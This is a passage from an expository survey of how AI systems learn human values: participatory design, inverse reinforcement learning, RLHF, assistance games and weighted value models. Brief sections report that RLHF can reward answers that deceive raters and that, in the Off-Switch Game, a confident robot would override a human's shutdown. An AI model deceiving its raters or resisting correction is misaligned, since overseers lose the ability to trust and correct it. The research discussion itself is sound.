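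Lee and colleagues measured the algorithm's effects by running it on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and comparing its choices with the dispatchers' own.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index: 0 is perfectly equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
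| Median poverty rate in the areas receiving food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance per delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better than the dispatchers on both fairness and distance, which suggests that the dispatchers' habits had been making both worse. But this was a simulation that left out organisations that were closed or did not accept the type of food, while real dispatchers also have to find one that answers the phone and agrees to take the food. The researchers also did not compare their algorithm with one that engineers had designed alone for the same goals, so the gains may come more from using an algorithm than from participation.

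Some of this work has since reached everyday use. Food Rescue Hero, whose software 412 Food Rescue uses, worked with Lee and another researcher to identify what matters in choosing a recipient, then built a tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a ranking that favours organisations that are nearby or have not received food for a while. It mentions no personal models or votes. The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the data do not cover every area the software serves. The number of donations to the organisations that had received the fewest has doubled since the launch, according to Ridge's *People Over Algorithms*. Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, gives no comparison group, and some of these organisations would probably have received more food anyway as the network grew.

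### Shaping values while using a system

Participants in WeBuildAI set their weights before the algorithm made any decisions. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) think this is too early for many values, because people notice what matters to them when a system gets it wrong. They studied how users might correct a language model while using it, and their participants were researchers who use such models in their work.

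For two weeks, twelve participants from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities kept a diary of moments when a model's response did not fit the situation. Each then joined one of four workshops of about three hours, where groups discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which values it had put at risk. To get beyond rewriting prompts, participants then chose pictures as metaphors for a better way of working with the model. One participant compared it to herding goats, which mostly need light guidance but sometimes go rogue. Finally, everyone sketched an interface.

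Many diary entries concerned plain errors, such as invented authors and sources. Others involved values more directly. One participant asked about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked how to protect research participants from distress and received a suggestion from the model that excluding people in a mental health crisis would make the study less true to lived experience. Some participants reported no problems. The values participants identified included scientific integrity and reliability, as well as personal commitments such as sustainability and care for others.

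Participants wanted to adjust the model, understand its assumptions, share responsibility with other users and sometimes not use it at all. They sketched a world map showing where a model's material came from, sliders for trading one value against another, and a daily limit on use. Many sketches didn't specify how a control would change the model, and nobody built or tested one. The researchers recruited through their own academic networks and defined misalignment very broadly. The study is therefore better evidence of what users might want than of how often their values are at risk.

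Giving users more control also does not give a say to everyone a system affects. In the mental health example, the participants in the planned study were most at risk, but they were not using the model.

### Consultation without power

People can be invited to take part without being given any control. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 *ladder of citizen participation* ranks forms of participation by how much power people have, from manipulation at the bottom to "citizen control" at the top. Arnstein, whom Birhane and colleagues quote, called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Such participation lets those in charge say they considered every side while only some sides benefit.

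Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers on participatory AI projects using a similar scale, which runs from consulting people to letting them own the process. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or objectives. Eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose who took part in 74 projects, and only 18 projects met with the same people more than once.

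None of the reviewed projects let participants rule out AI, but Delgado and colleagues selected papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed any project that participants had stopped at the outset. This selection is less likely to explain the review's other counts, since the 12 researchers and practitioners they interviewed described the same pattern and blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets.

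By this standard, participants in WeBuildAI had unusual influence, since their weights determined the rankings. But the non-profit had already decided it wanted an algorithm, and the researchers made the final selection of factors. Delgado and colleagues also criticise two kinds of substitute that the project used. People who speak for others, such as food pantry staff speaking for clients, may misrepresent them. And a model trained to vote for someone captures their views only at one moment. An interviewee who had built a system for allocating resources said participants' priorities changed so much during the process that modelling them was like "trying to hit a moving target".

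Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation washing", in which companies use the language of participation to make exploitation look respectable. They note that huge numbers of people already take part in machine learning by labelling images, solving CAPTCHA puzzles or just using the web, often without pay or any say in the result. They also argue that meaningful participation conflicts with the industry's business model, because it has to start again in each setting, while companies profit by spreading one product across many settings at little extra cost.

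Birhane and colleagues find a precedent in the British Empire, which ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and used their authority to make colonial rule look legitimate. They see a similar risk today in Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people who build translation tools for African languages. Members set their own agendas by vote and move freely between roles, yet a large company could use the data they produce to build products that bring their communities little benefit. Birhane and colleagues also argue that participation run by private organisations cannot replace democratic government, because citizens have rights against their governments that workshop participants do not have against a company.

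### Replies and proposals for wider participation

Some practitioners reply that limited participation is still better than none. One of Delgado's interviewees admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought that even this brought a system closer to what people needed. Another defended models that vote on people's behalf, arguing that nobody can vote on 100 donations a day. Delgado and colleagues accept that not every project has to hand over control. But they think a token exercise can be worse than nothing if it replaces a more serious one, so they want each project to state in advance which decisions participants can make.

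How much control people need also depends on the decision. Lee and colleagues think an organisation can reasonably design an algorithm alone if everyone accepts the goal, such as minimising driving time. They recommend direct participation where trust is essential or people disagree about what balance is fair. Even then, they would limit participants' influence with principles everyone could accept, since some participants might hold unacceptable views. This brings back the problem of choosing principles fairly.

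Communities can also keep control of their data. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to give companies the data because they wanted Māori people to build the technology and benefit most from it. Birhane and colleagues present this as participation that includes the power to refuse. The refusal worked because the community had something companies wanted, which is usually not true of people subject to a hiring or welfare algorithm.

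Others are trying to involve far more people. Companies that develop language models have asked members of the public to help write the models' rules. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, propose letting people contribute whole models. They wrote to 236 researchers, collected 61 language models and joined up to 32 of them into larger systems. Some of these systems send each question to the most suitable model, some have the models comment on each other's answers, and others combine the models' parameters. The best combinations beat the strongest single-developer models in the comparison by up to 15% across 15 tasks, although those single-developer models dated from around 2024.

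Under this proposal, contributors could withdraw their models, which would give them more leverage than people who only answer a survey. But the organisers chose the 32 models for the main experiments by their scores on standard tests, and the most successful methods changed the models' parameters, so a contributor's original priorities might be lost. All the contributors were academic researchers. Taking part required having one's own language model, and few of the people affected by AI systems have one.

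## Inferring values from behaviour

Participation takes time, and most of the people a system affects will never be asked to take part. But people's everyday actions reflect what they care about, and machine-learning researchers have developed ways to infer an objective from those actions.

The best argument for inferring values from behaviour is that nobody can write down everything they care about. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning does not specify what reward would train a robot to "clean a table or scramble an egg". A written objective for scrambling an egg would leave out most of what a cook takes for granted, such as not flooding the kitchen. An observer could learn much of this by watching the cook, just as the typesetters in the UTOPIA project could show skills they could hardly describe.

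A learned objective can also apply in situations that nobody recorded or described. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged creature. A system that had learned to imitate demonstrations of walking failed completely. A system using a reward function learned from demonstrations could develop a new crawling gait, because the reward function still defined a goal when the old movements stopped working.

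### Markov decision processes

Most of these methods describe behaviour as a *Markov decision process*, a model of someone who makes a series of choices in a partly unpredictable world. It has five parts:

- S, the set of possible states, such as the street corners where a walker might be standing
- A, the set of actions, such as the streets she can take from each corner
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
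- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- β, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the walker got there. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value, starting from state s₀, is the expected total of discounted rewards:

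V(s₀) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …]

If the discount factor β is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function r and the computer searches for the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the behaviour and searches for r.

### From behaviour to a reward function

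Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to machine learning in 2000. They assumed that the person being observed behaves optimally and asked which reward functions would make that behaviour at least as good as any alternative. There are always many. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything the person does. They therefore proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

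In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed that a machine can sometimes do without the right answer. Suppose the reward for a walk is a weighted sum of *features*, such as minutes spent and busy roads crossed:

reward = θ₁ × minutes + θ₂ × crossings

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown weights, probably negative. If a machine's routes match the person's in average minutes and average number of busy roads crossed, they earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. The machine can therefore do as well as the person, but matching the averages doesn't reveal the weights, and different policies can have the same averages. Someone whose walks average 12 minutes might always take a 12-minute route or might alternate between 10-minute and 14-minute routes.

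Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this in 2008 by adding the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the policies that match the averages, their method picks the most random one, since this assumes the least beyond what the data show. It also allows for people who are inconsistent, which the margin method handles badly. If actions have predictable results, as they do on a street map, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

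P(path) = exp(R(path)) / sum of exp(R) over all possible paths

A path whose reward is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. To fit the weights, the computer starts with a guess. It works backwards from the destination to find the policy the guess implies, then forwards to predict how often that policy would use each street. If real walkers cross fewer busy roads than predicted, the computer lowers the weight on crossings and tries again. It stops when the predicted averages match the observed ones.

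### A walker with two routes

Suppose a walker can get to work by a busy route that takes 10 minutes or a quiet one that takes 14. She takes the quiet route 80% of the time. With only two paths, the maximum-entropy formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, so

R(quiet) − R(busy) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

The quiet route scores 1.39 higher even though it takes four minutes longer, so quiet must be worth 1.39 plus whatever the extra minutes take off the score. If each minute lowers the score by 0.2, the four minutes lower it by 0.8 and quiet is worth 1.39 + 0.8 = 2.19. But the data don't establish the figure of 0.2. The table shows the results of other assumptions, and its last column gives the prediction under each one if roadworks lengthened the quiet route to 20 minutes.

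| Assumed cost of a minute | Value of quiet | Value of quiet in minutes | Predicted use of a 20-minute quiet route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 17.9 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 2.19 | 10.9 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 3.39 | 6.8 | 17% |

All three versions fit her current behaviour perfectly, so watching her for another ten years would not tell us which is right unless something about the routes changed. The roadworks would help because the three versions would then give different predictions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant, though other proofs show limits to what can be inferred from behaviour.

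### The same model in economics

Economists were estimating rewards from behaviour well before Ng and Russell. In 1987, John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended a standard economic model of single choices to sequences of choices. In his model, the person always picks the best option but has reasons that the observer can't see. Each action's reward is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε stands for the unseen reasons. If ε follows a particular lopsided bell-shaped distribution, the probability of each action has the same exponential form as in maximum-entropy IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) says that the two approaches reduce to "the same mathematical object".

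Economists and IRL researchers both calculate 1.39, but they interpret our walker's choices differently. She takes the busy route one day in five. An economist would suppose that she had a reason, such as being late or needing to buy bread. IRL researchers usually treat the variation as randomness in her choices, and some versions of IRL treat it as error. A navigation app that always sent her the quiet way would be correcting a mistake if the busy route was an error, but if she had a reason for taking it, the app would be giving her the wrong route one day in five.

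Economists infer values mainly to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried, while machine-learning researchers mainly want to train systems that behave well. For example, one team of economists estimated what Danish car buyers want and used the results to simulate lower taxes on new cars combined with higher taxes on petrol. They found that this could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

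Both need extra assumptions to settle on one reward function. Economists often assume that some action, such as doing nothing, has a reward of zero, which plays the same role as the assumed cost of a minute. Rawat and Rust call the zero-reward assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong choice can make predictions about new situations inaccurate even when the model fits existing behaviour perfectly.

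### Route preferences in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues describe the largest published use of IRL they know of. They modelled the world's roads as a Markov decision process with 200 million states, one for each road segment, and trained on 110 million trips people had made with navigation switched on. Their largest reward function had 360 million parameters.

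Google's researchers had a practical reason to learn rewards instead of imitating routes directly. A computer can calculate the reward for every road segment once and store it. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary search program finds the route with the highest total reward, even if no recorded trip connected the two places.

Maximum-entropy IRL was slow at this scale because it considers every possible path. The researchers applied its random policy only to the next few steps and assumed the driver takes the single best route after that. The method worked best with ten steps, training 70% faster than the full method and predicting slightly more accurately, possibly because people also look closely at nearby options and only roughly at distant ones.

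The researchers compared the result with the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a recommendation as correct only if it exactly matched the route the driver took.

| | Hand-tuned routes | Learned rewards | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 16% |
| Two-wheelers, test cities | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24% |

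The researchers report these gains as a "16–24% improvement in route quality". The gains count only exact matches, which is a demanding test, and average overlap with the real driving routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. The new algorithm was only 0.2–0.4% more accurate than the next-best form of IRL, so most of the improvement came from learning rewards at all and from using a large model.

About half of the driving gain in the test cities came from giving each road segment its own adjustable number, which can correct mistakes in the map as well as record preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error, so the reward isn't evidence that drivers especially liked the road.

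Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some learned rewards will not reflect what users prefer. The trips also all came from people using navigation, some of whom were probably following the app's suggestions. The model may therefore have partly learned to favour the routes Google was already recommending.

### Learning from human feedback

Drivers leave a record of their choices, but no such record shows how a language model ought to answer a question. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, then use the comparisons to learn a reward function. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines elicitation with inference, since people state their preferences and the computer infers a reward function that would explain them.

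The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to score each answer given its prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person picks A over B.

Training adjusts the network, usually by minimising a penalty of −ln P for the answer the person chose. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, P is 73% for A. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If they chose B, it is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The formula in the kidney study scored eight fixed patients, but a reward model can also score answers that nobody has compared, because it learns which features of a text go with being chosen. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the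 language model to write answers that score highly.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out two weaknesses. A misleading answer can fool the people comparing replies, and training then rewards deception. People also usually compare single replies, so the model has little incentive to ask a question now that would help it give a better answer later. Both problems arise because the system tries to win approval for each reply, and approval is only a rough guide to whether the system has helped someone.

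### Assistance games

A related problem is that IRL treats the person as someone to observe and copy. *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) gives the example of a machine that watches someone drink coffee every morning and learns that it should drink coffee itself. IRL also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, although people who want help often try to show what they mean.

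*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both share the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The reward is r(s, aH, aR; θ), where s is the state of the world, aH and aR are the human's and robot's actions, and θ represents what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it watches the human act. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

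In an assistance game, a person's best action may differ from the one that would be best if they were working alone. Malik and colleagues (2018) give a cooking example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human wants one of two recipes, and picking up an ingredient could mislead the robot about which. She therefore waits for a turn, which would waste time if she were alone but lets the robot infer which recipe she wants. However, Osa and colleagues (2018) note in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that people may find it easier to do a task normally than to work out how best to teach it.

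A robot that ignores the possibility that a human is teaching it can be impossible to correct, at least in the short term. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a human and a robot who take turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. If the human wants an L, she can sensibly add the next block at the side or on top. If she wants the other shape, she can sensibly add it only at the side.

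Suppose she wants the other shape, but the robot starts with a probability of only 30% for it. She puts a block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that someone who wanted an L would have done this half the time, so its new probability for the other shape is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

The L is still more likely, so the robot finishes it. A block on top would have led to the same result, so she had no way to stop it. A robot that expects teaching would reason that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, because only that move rules out the other shape. It would therefore take the side block as a clear signal that she wants the other shape, and build that.

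Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where each goal has an action that can single it out, but they tested it only on the block example. One drawback is that someone who wanted an L and put a block at the side without thinking would now get the wrong shape. The researchers argue that the robot is still safer overall because the human can always steer it.

### Why uncertainty can make a machine accept correction

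*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot calculates a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows which it is and chooses well, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot has no reason to disable the switch if the human is rational, and that it strictly gains from waiting if it assigns some probability to both good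 and bad outcomes.

But people make mistakes. If the human in this example chose wrongly 30% of the time, waiting would be worth 3, which is still better than acting. At 40%, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. And if the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would do better to ignore anyone who was wrong more than 5% of the time. Sometimes we want this, as in the researchers' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a robot that was confident but mistaken about what people want would override an adult who was right.

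### Assistance games at larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their version of the computer game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant tries to help. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it points. The researchers' system, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting, which PPO had to learn at once. One part of its neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search program uses these predictions to choose what to do.

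The assistant needed a simulated human to train with. Models that maximised the reward built houses much faster than real people and were bad at predicting what people would do. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. With the trained assistant, this simulated builder needed 179 actions per house instead of 245. An assistant that had learned to imitate an expert helper reduced the number only to 241.

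Real participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block of the extra layer, it removed the rest. However, the researchers did not compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game. The participants were also building houses from set plans, so the assistant had to infer a goal assigned to them. The researchers suggest training language models similarly, with another model playing a user whose task the assistant has to discover.

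*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gives efficient learning algorithms for the human and the assistant in repeated games where the human's preferences can change from round to round. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Their guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, and assumes that the assistant's behaviour does not affect what the human wants.

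People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the person's choices become, on average, nearly as good as the best option, an observer can learn to predict that option but may never learn how much the person likes the others.

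### Is a route preference a value?

A value here means something that guides a person's choices across many situations, so a preference for one route over another is not yet a value. Our walker might take the quiet street because she values calm, because a car once hit her on the busy one, or because she likes a particular garden. If she had also chosen a quiet flat and a quiet office, calm would be a more convincing explanation. Google's model could not make this comparison because its data covered only trips. It also pooled the trips of everyone in a region, so its rewards do not describe any one driver.

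Philosophers who use "value" to mean what ought to be promoted would want more than an accurate model of preferences. Suppose drivers prefer a short cut past a primary school. A routing system with an accurate reward function would send more cars that way. The children and their parents do not choose the route, so their interests would count only if drivers already cared about them. Data from more trips would improve the estimate of drivers' preferences without adding anyone else's interests.

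A defender of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can reply that a navigation app does not need a theory of what is good, because people are entitled to choose their own way to work and an app that learns how they choose helps them do so. This premise is reasonable when the choice mostly affects the person making it. It is much weaker when the route runs past a school, and it would not justify allocating kidneys by copying past decisions.

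## Building an explicit model of a person's values

Our walker might take the quiet street for calm or for safety, and a single reward for that street would be the same either way. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to represent each value separately, by name, with a weight that people can inspect and dispute. Most of them work on multi-agent systems, in which programs act for different people and have to reach agreements with each other. A program that arranges a shared taxi for you needs a measure of how much extra time you would accept for a lower fare or less fuel, which one overall score for each journey does not provide.

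Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues argue in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that alignment is a problem with several objectives, so a system should have a separate reward for each value. A traveller who sees that an app gives comfort 90% of the weight can object, but nobody could usefully object to one of the 360 million parameters in Google's largest reward function. Separate rewards should also make a system easier to adapt, because once it has learned what sustainability means for a car journey, it needs only a few weights to serve a new person.

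### General lists of values

Building an explicit model requires someone to choose which values to name. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He identifies ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, with values that have similar motives, such as power and achievement, next to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. For example, pursuing your own success can get in the way of helping people who need you. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values.

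Samples from 67 nations support the circular structure, although people differ widely in how important they find each value. Researchers in 18 countries added survey questions about values they thought the list might have missed, but the responses revealed no further basic value. Schwartz accepts that nobody can definitively test whether the list is complete.

Schwartz's theory appeals to computer scientists partly because it connects values with action. Most choices affect several values at once, so what people do depends on the trade-off between them. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are rarely conscious of this until their values conflict. Giving each value a weight is a natural way to model such trade-offs, though Schwartz claims only that people order their values by importance, which they can do without adding them up.

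The other well-known list comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed to explain why similar moral themes recur in very different cultures. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) proposes that people are born with a "first draft" of morality that cultures then build on. The usual list of foundations is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It is narrower than Schwartz's, which also includes motives such as pleasure and power.

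### Values for a particular decision

General lists of values can be too abstract to help with a real decision. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a government planning a switch to green energy. The government could ask citizens to choose between security and self-direction, both on Schwartz's list, or between preserving the landscape and energy independence. Liscio and colleagues expect the second question to be easier to answer and more useful to the government. People's priorities also change with context. Someone who usually puts freedom before safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

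The Axies method starts from what people have written about a decision. One source was a Dutch consultation on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, with about 60,000 opinions. No one could read them all, so software shows each reader the opinion least like those the group has already seen and the values that reader has already noted. The reader names any new value behind the opinion and adds keywords, and the group then merges its lists. One participant wrote that "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". The resulting values included mental health, with loneliness among its keywords.

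Six people in two groups used Axies to draw up lists of values for COVID-19 and for energy policy. Two policy experts and 72 online workers then compared these with Schwartz's list. The new lists were more specific to their contexts and easier to use for labelling opinions, and the two groups produced consistent results. However, the citizens whose opinions formed the basis of the lists had no say in how readers interpreted those opinions.

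People seem to use both general values and values specific to a context. The researchers who kept diaries for Arzberger and colleagues named replicability and nuance, which belong to research, as well as general commitments such as respect. *Values in the Wild* (2025) analyses conversations with the language model Claude and identifies 3,307 distinct values in its responses. These included equivalents of all of Schwartz's values, along with others, such as "logical coherence", that few standard lists contain. A new list for every context would capture more of these, but it would make it harder to tell whether someone who wants to preserve the landscape and someone who wants to protect a historic street care about the same thing.

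### Identifying, estimating and aggregating values

Choosing a list is only part of *value inference*, which means working out from people's actions or words which values they hold and how they rank them. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the work into three steps:

1. *Identification* finds the values that matter for a decision.
2. *Estimation* works out each person's *value system*, meaning their values together with the weight or rank they give to each.
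3. *Aggregation* combines the individual value systems into one for the group, or into several if people fall into distinct camps.

In a hypothetical example, a government consults the public online about COVID-19 rules. Participants discuss proposals and vote on them, and software estimates their values from what they do and write. The estimate for one participant, Amber, differs noticeably from the group's values. She may really disagree with the others, or there could be a mistake at any of the three steps.

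Suppose Amber argued for letting visitors back into nursing homes because residents were lonely. If the list of values omits mental health, the software might count her argument as support for freedom, which is an error of identification. If the list includes mental health but the software misclassified her argument, the error is in estimation. Amber may also accept the description of her own values but doubt that the group's are so different. Someone should then check the aggregation, because the method may have favoured the majority, so that many people like Amber hardly affected the result.

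Liscio and colleagues want a software agent to help Amber find out which it is. The agent could show her the values it found in her arguments, or ask why she voted for a particular proposal. Amber could then discuss the results with other participants, who might decide to add a value to the list or improve the software's handling of a minority language. The researchers insist that people take part in these corrections because they think much of what people value is implicit and only becomes clear to them in concrete situations. For the same reason, they consider neither a questionnaire nor a record of behaviour enough.

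Liscio and colleagues have not tested this proposal. The agent starts investigating because Amber's values differ from the group's, so if the software had misread her in a way that made her look typical, it would not have investigated. People with unusual views would also face more questions than everyone else, and some might give in. A fairer system would also check a random sample of participants.

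### One reward for each value

The estimation step needs a precise model. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides this model into two parts. The first, the *grounding*, specifies what each value means in a particular setting by scoring how well each option serves it. The researchers assume that everyone shares it. The second is a set of weights, specific to each person, that determine how much each value counts.

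In one example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower motorway route that uses much less fuel. The two values are efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel use. The driver wants to minimise both time and fuel, so the scores are negative and a number closer to zero is better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 | Total with weights 3 and 1 |
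|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

The motorway scores 0.3 lower than the city route on efficiency but 0.8 higher on sustainability. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability therefore takes the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to her. The two routes tie when the ratio of her efficiency weight to her sustainability weight is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and anyone with a higher ratio takes the city route. An observer who sees her take the motorway once can conclude only that her ratio is below 2.7.

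The weights also depend on the units. If we measured fuel in units half as large, the sustainability scores would double to −4.0 and −2.4. The same driver would then need weights of 2 and 0.5, and efficiency would appear to matter four times as much to her as sustainability. Interpreting the weights therefore requires looking at the grounding as well.

For longer series of choices, each value has its own reward function, and a person's overall reward is the weighted sum

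R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

where the weights w are never negative. Each road segment on a journey has one reward for time and another for fuel, and adding these up along the route gives the two scores.

### Learning the grounding and the weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding from comparisons made by experts and the weights from each person's behaviour. They use comparisons for the grounding because behaviour shows only the best option. If someone who cares about sustainability always takes the train, we learn that the train beats the car and the plane, but not whether the car beats the plane.

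The experts don't just choose between two routes. They state how strongly one serves a value better than the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the weighted sum depends on how far apart the routes' scores are. The researchers calculate this with the Bradley–Terry formula, which here gives the strength of a preference instead of the probability of a choice. In the example, the city route should get 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)), or 0.57, against the motorway on efficiency, and 1/(1 + exp(0.8)), or 0.31, on sustainability. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce the experts' numbers. Experts who cannot be so precise could rate each route on a simple scale, and the software would convert the ratings.

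Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weights that best explain each person's behaviour. The grounding is already fixed, so it has to find only two or three weights per person.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The researchers first tried this on a simulated fire in a tall building, with 1,200 possible situations and seven actions. A firefighter might value *professionalism*, which means following good practice, or *proximity*, which here means saving as many lives as possible even in dangerous conditions. Evacuating people from a severe fire serves proximity but may be unprofessional if it risks the firefighter's own life.

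After training on 10,000 comparisons, the learned grounding agreed with the true one in more than 98% of test comparisons. The researchers then simulated six firefighters, whose weights ranged from entirely on professionalism to entirely on proximity. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones and correctly predicted more than 99% of each firefighter's preferences between random courses of action.

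The other test used 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai's road network. Ten simulated drivers cared about sustainability (using little fuel), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (saving time). The software learned the grounding almost perfectly, and for every driver its weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties. But some of the weights were wrong. The table shows four of the drivers, with weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency in that order.

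| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences between random routes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The second driver does not care about sustainability, but the model gives it about 15% of the weight. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can explain the same routes. The error does not matter if the aim is only to reproduce the driver's current routes, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to inspect the weights, because the driver's behaviour would never reveal it.

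The mistake would matter if travel time and fuel use were no longer correlated. Suppose the driver buys a new car, and one route is 0.1 worse than another on efficiency but 0.4 better on sustainability, with no difference in comfort. The driver would reject that route, but the learned weights would rank it higher because 0.148 × 0.4 is greater than 0.447 × 0.1. Asking drivers to compare routes like these would help separate the two values.

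Both tests were also easier than real life. The simulated people had fixed weights and chose by adding up their values. The software also had access to their exact policies, whereas a real observer would have to estimate them from a limited number of choices. The results show that the method can recover a weighted sum where one exists, but not that people's values work this way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they have not yet tested the method on real series of choices.

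### Real train passengers

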